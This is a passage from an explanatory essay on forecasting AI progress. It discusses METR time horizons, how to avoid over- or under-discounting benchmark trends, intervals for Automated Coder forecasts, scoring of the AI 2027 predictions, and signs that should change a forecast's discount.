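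The same post assumed that AI would roughly double the pace of companies' research once models had horizons of about six months, which it expected in early 2028 if the fast trend continued. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was already twice as fast by October 2026, mostly because of AI, when the best horizons were about a working week, or roughly 1/25 of six months' work. The post's horizon trend was accurate, but if METR's estimate is right, the post greatly underestimated how much models with a given horizon would speed up research.

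Cotra's January forecast of time horizons and the early failures on ARC-AGI misled people in similar ways. Several habits can lead to such errors.

A forecaster can discount a growth curve too much by counting only the benchmark flaws that exaggerate ability, such as leaked answers, and overlooking those that hide it, such as impossible tasks. This is selecting the evidence, just as an operator of driverless cars selects easy streets.

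Another mistake is to count a discount twice. The accounting firm's 48-minute horizon came from its own messy records, so it already includes the effect of messiness. If the firm then divided it by another factor of ten because "real work is messier than benchmarks", it would be adding time to its forecast for an obstacle it had already measured. The added time would be 13 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months, or five and a half years if it doubles every 20 months.

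Forecasters can also mistake a temporary obstacle for a lasting one. Lost reasoning held GPT-5.6 back on ARC-AGI-3, for example, but a change of settings fixed the problem. An obstacle that engineers can remove in a week should lower the estimate of current performance but hardly change a five-year forecast.

Too large a discount can do as much harm as too small a one. Suppose a university is deciding how many accountants to train, and their work could be automated in either two years or nine. If it plans for nine years and automation arrives in two, students will graduate into jobs that have largely disappeared. If it plans for two and automation takes nine, it may close a course that employers needed for another seven years. Which date is the conservative choice depends on which mistake would do more harm.

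### Intervals and scores

When a difficulty group has no data, the forecaster should run the calculation with several growth rates. Suppose the accounting firm thinks there is a 60% chance that the horizon on its work doubles every 4 months and a 40% chance that it doubles every 20. The average of the two delays, weighted by their probabilities, is about five years, but the agent doesn't arrive at that time in either case. A more useful forecast gives a 60% chance that it arrives in about two years and a 40% chance that it takes more than nine. The firm can then plan for both cases and look for evidence that distinguishes them.

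Published forecasts show how wide honest intervals can be. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for an Automated Coder, assuming that companies proceed as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
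| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters worked together and shared a model, yet their earliest dates for an Automated Coder differ by five months and their latest by forty years. Recent trends limit how soon it could plausibly arrive, but they are little help in estimating how long an unexpected obstacle might last. Bengio and colleagues also considered it plausible that AI progress until 2030 would slow or plateau, continue at the current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

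Scoring a forecast shows whether its discount was about right. The AI Futures Project did this for *AI 2027*, its scenario of AI progress from 2025 through 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each numerical prediction with what happened and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, something the scenario placed two years after its start would take about three. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised the estimate to about 75%.

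The 65% figure averages over categories of prediction. Weighting every prediction equally raised it to 75%, or to 84% using the median instead of the mean. Forecasters should therefore choose the scoring rule before they know the outcome. They should also score each quantity separately. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario, although most of the earlier measures had been behind it. A single average would have led them to move every date later, even though the date for the research speed-up needed to move earlier.

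One surprising result does not prove a model wrong. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 4% chance, about one in 25 of them will happen. But the result should shift trust towards models that assigned it a higher probability. If a rival model had assigned the 1.7-fold speed-up a 20% chance, its odds of being the better model would have increased fivefold.

### Signs that should change the discount

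A forecaster can revise the discount before the final outcome is known by watching the right measurements:

| What to watch | Smaller discount | Larger discount |
|---|---|---|
| New conditions | The system performs well in them without special engineering | Each new area needs its own maps, rules or training data |
| Hardest difficulty group | Odds of success rise as fast as in the easy groups | Odds of success stay flat while the average rises |
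| Source of growth | Each vehicle or user gets better results | The operator adds vehicles or users |
| Human help | Requests per job fall as jobs get harder | Requests per job stay constant or staff numbers rise with use |
| Repaired failures | One fix also prevents related failures | The same failure returns after a fix |
| New test tasks | Scores match those on older tasks of similar difficulty | Scores fall when researchers rename files or reword questions |
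| Required reliability | The 80% and 50% horizons grow together | Only the 50% horizon grows |
| Feedback | Researchers build a cheap, accurate check for the work | Only experts can judge the work, and only months later |

Entering a new condition is weaker evidence of general capability than performing well in it. Waymo's cars entered freeways without special software but then failed at roadworks, so forecasters should not have reduced the discount. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3's private games was a better reason to reduce it.

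Comparing time horizons at different reliability levels can also mislead over short periods. In early 2026, readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that 50% horizons had jumped while 80% horizons had returned to a slower trend, although the two had previously grown together. Some METR staff suspected that the latest 50% estimates, which came from a nearly saturated test suite, were partly noise. A forecaster should then wait for results on harder tasks before changing the discount much.

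A forecaster can calculate how far to revise a forecast. Suppose the accounting firm starts with equal confidence in doubling times of 4 and 20 months. A year later, the horizon on its accounts has grown fivefold, from 48 minutes to 4 hours. That is 2.3 doublings, compared with 3 expected at the fast rate and 0.6 at the slow one. If the measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one doubling, this result is about 3.5 times as likely under the fast rate. The firm's confidence in the fast rate should therefore rise from 50% to about 78%. That leaves about a 22% chance of the slow rate, in which case the firm will need an accountant for the rest of the decade.
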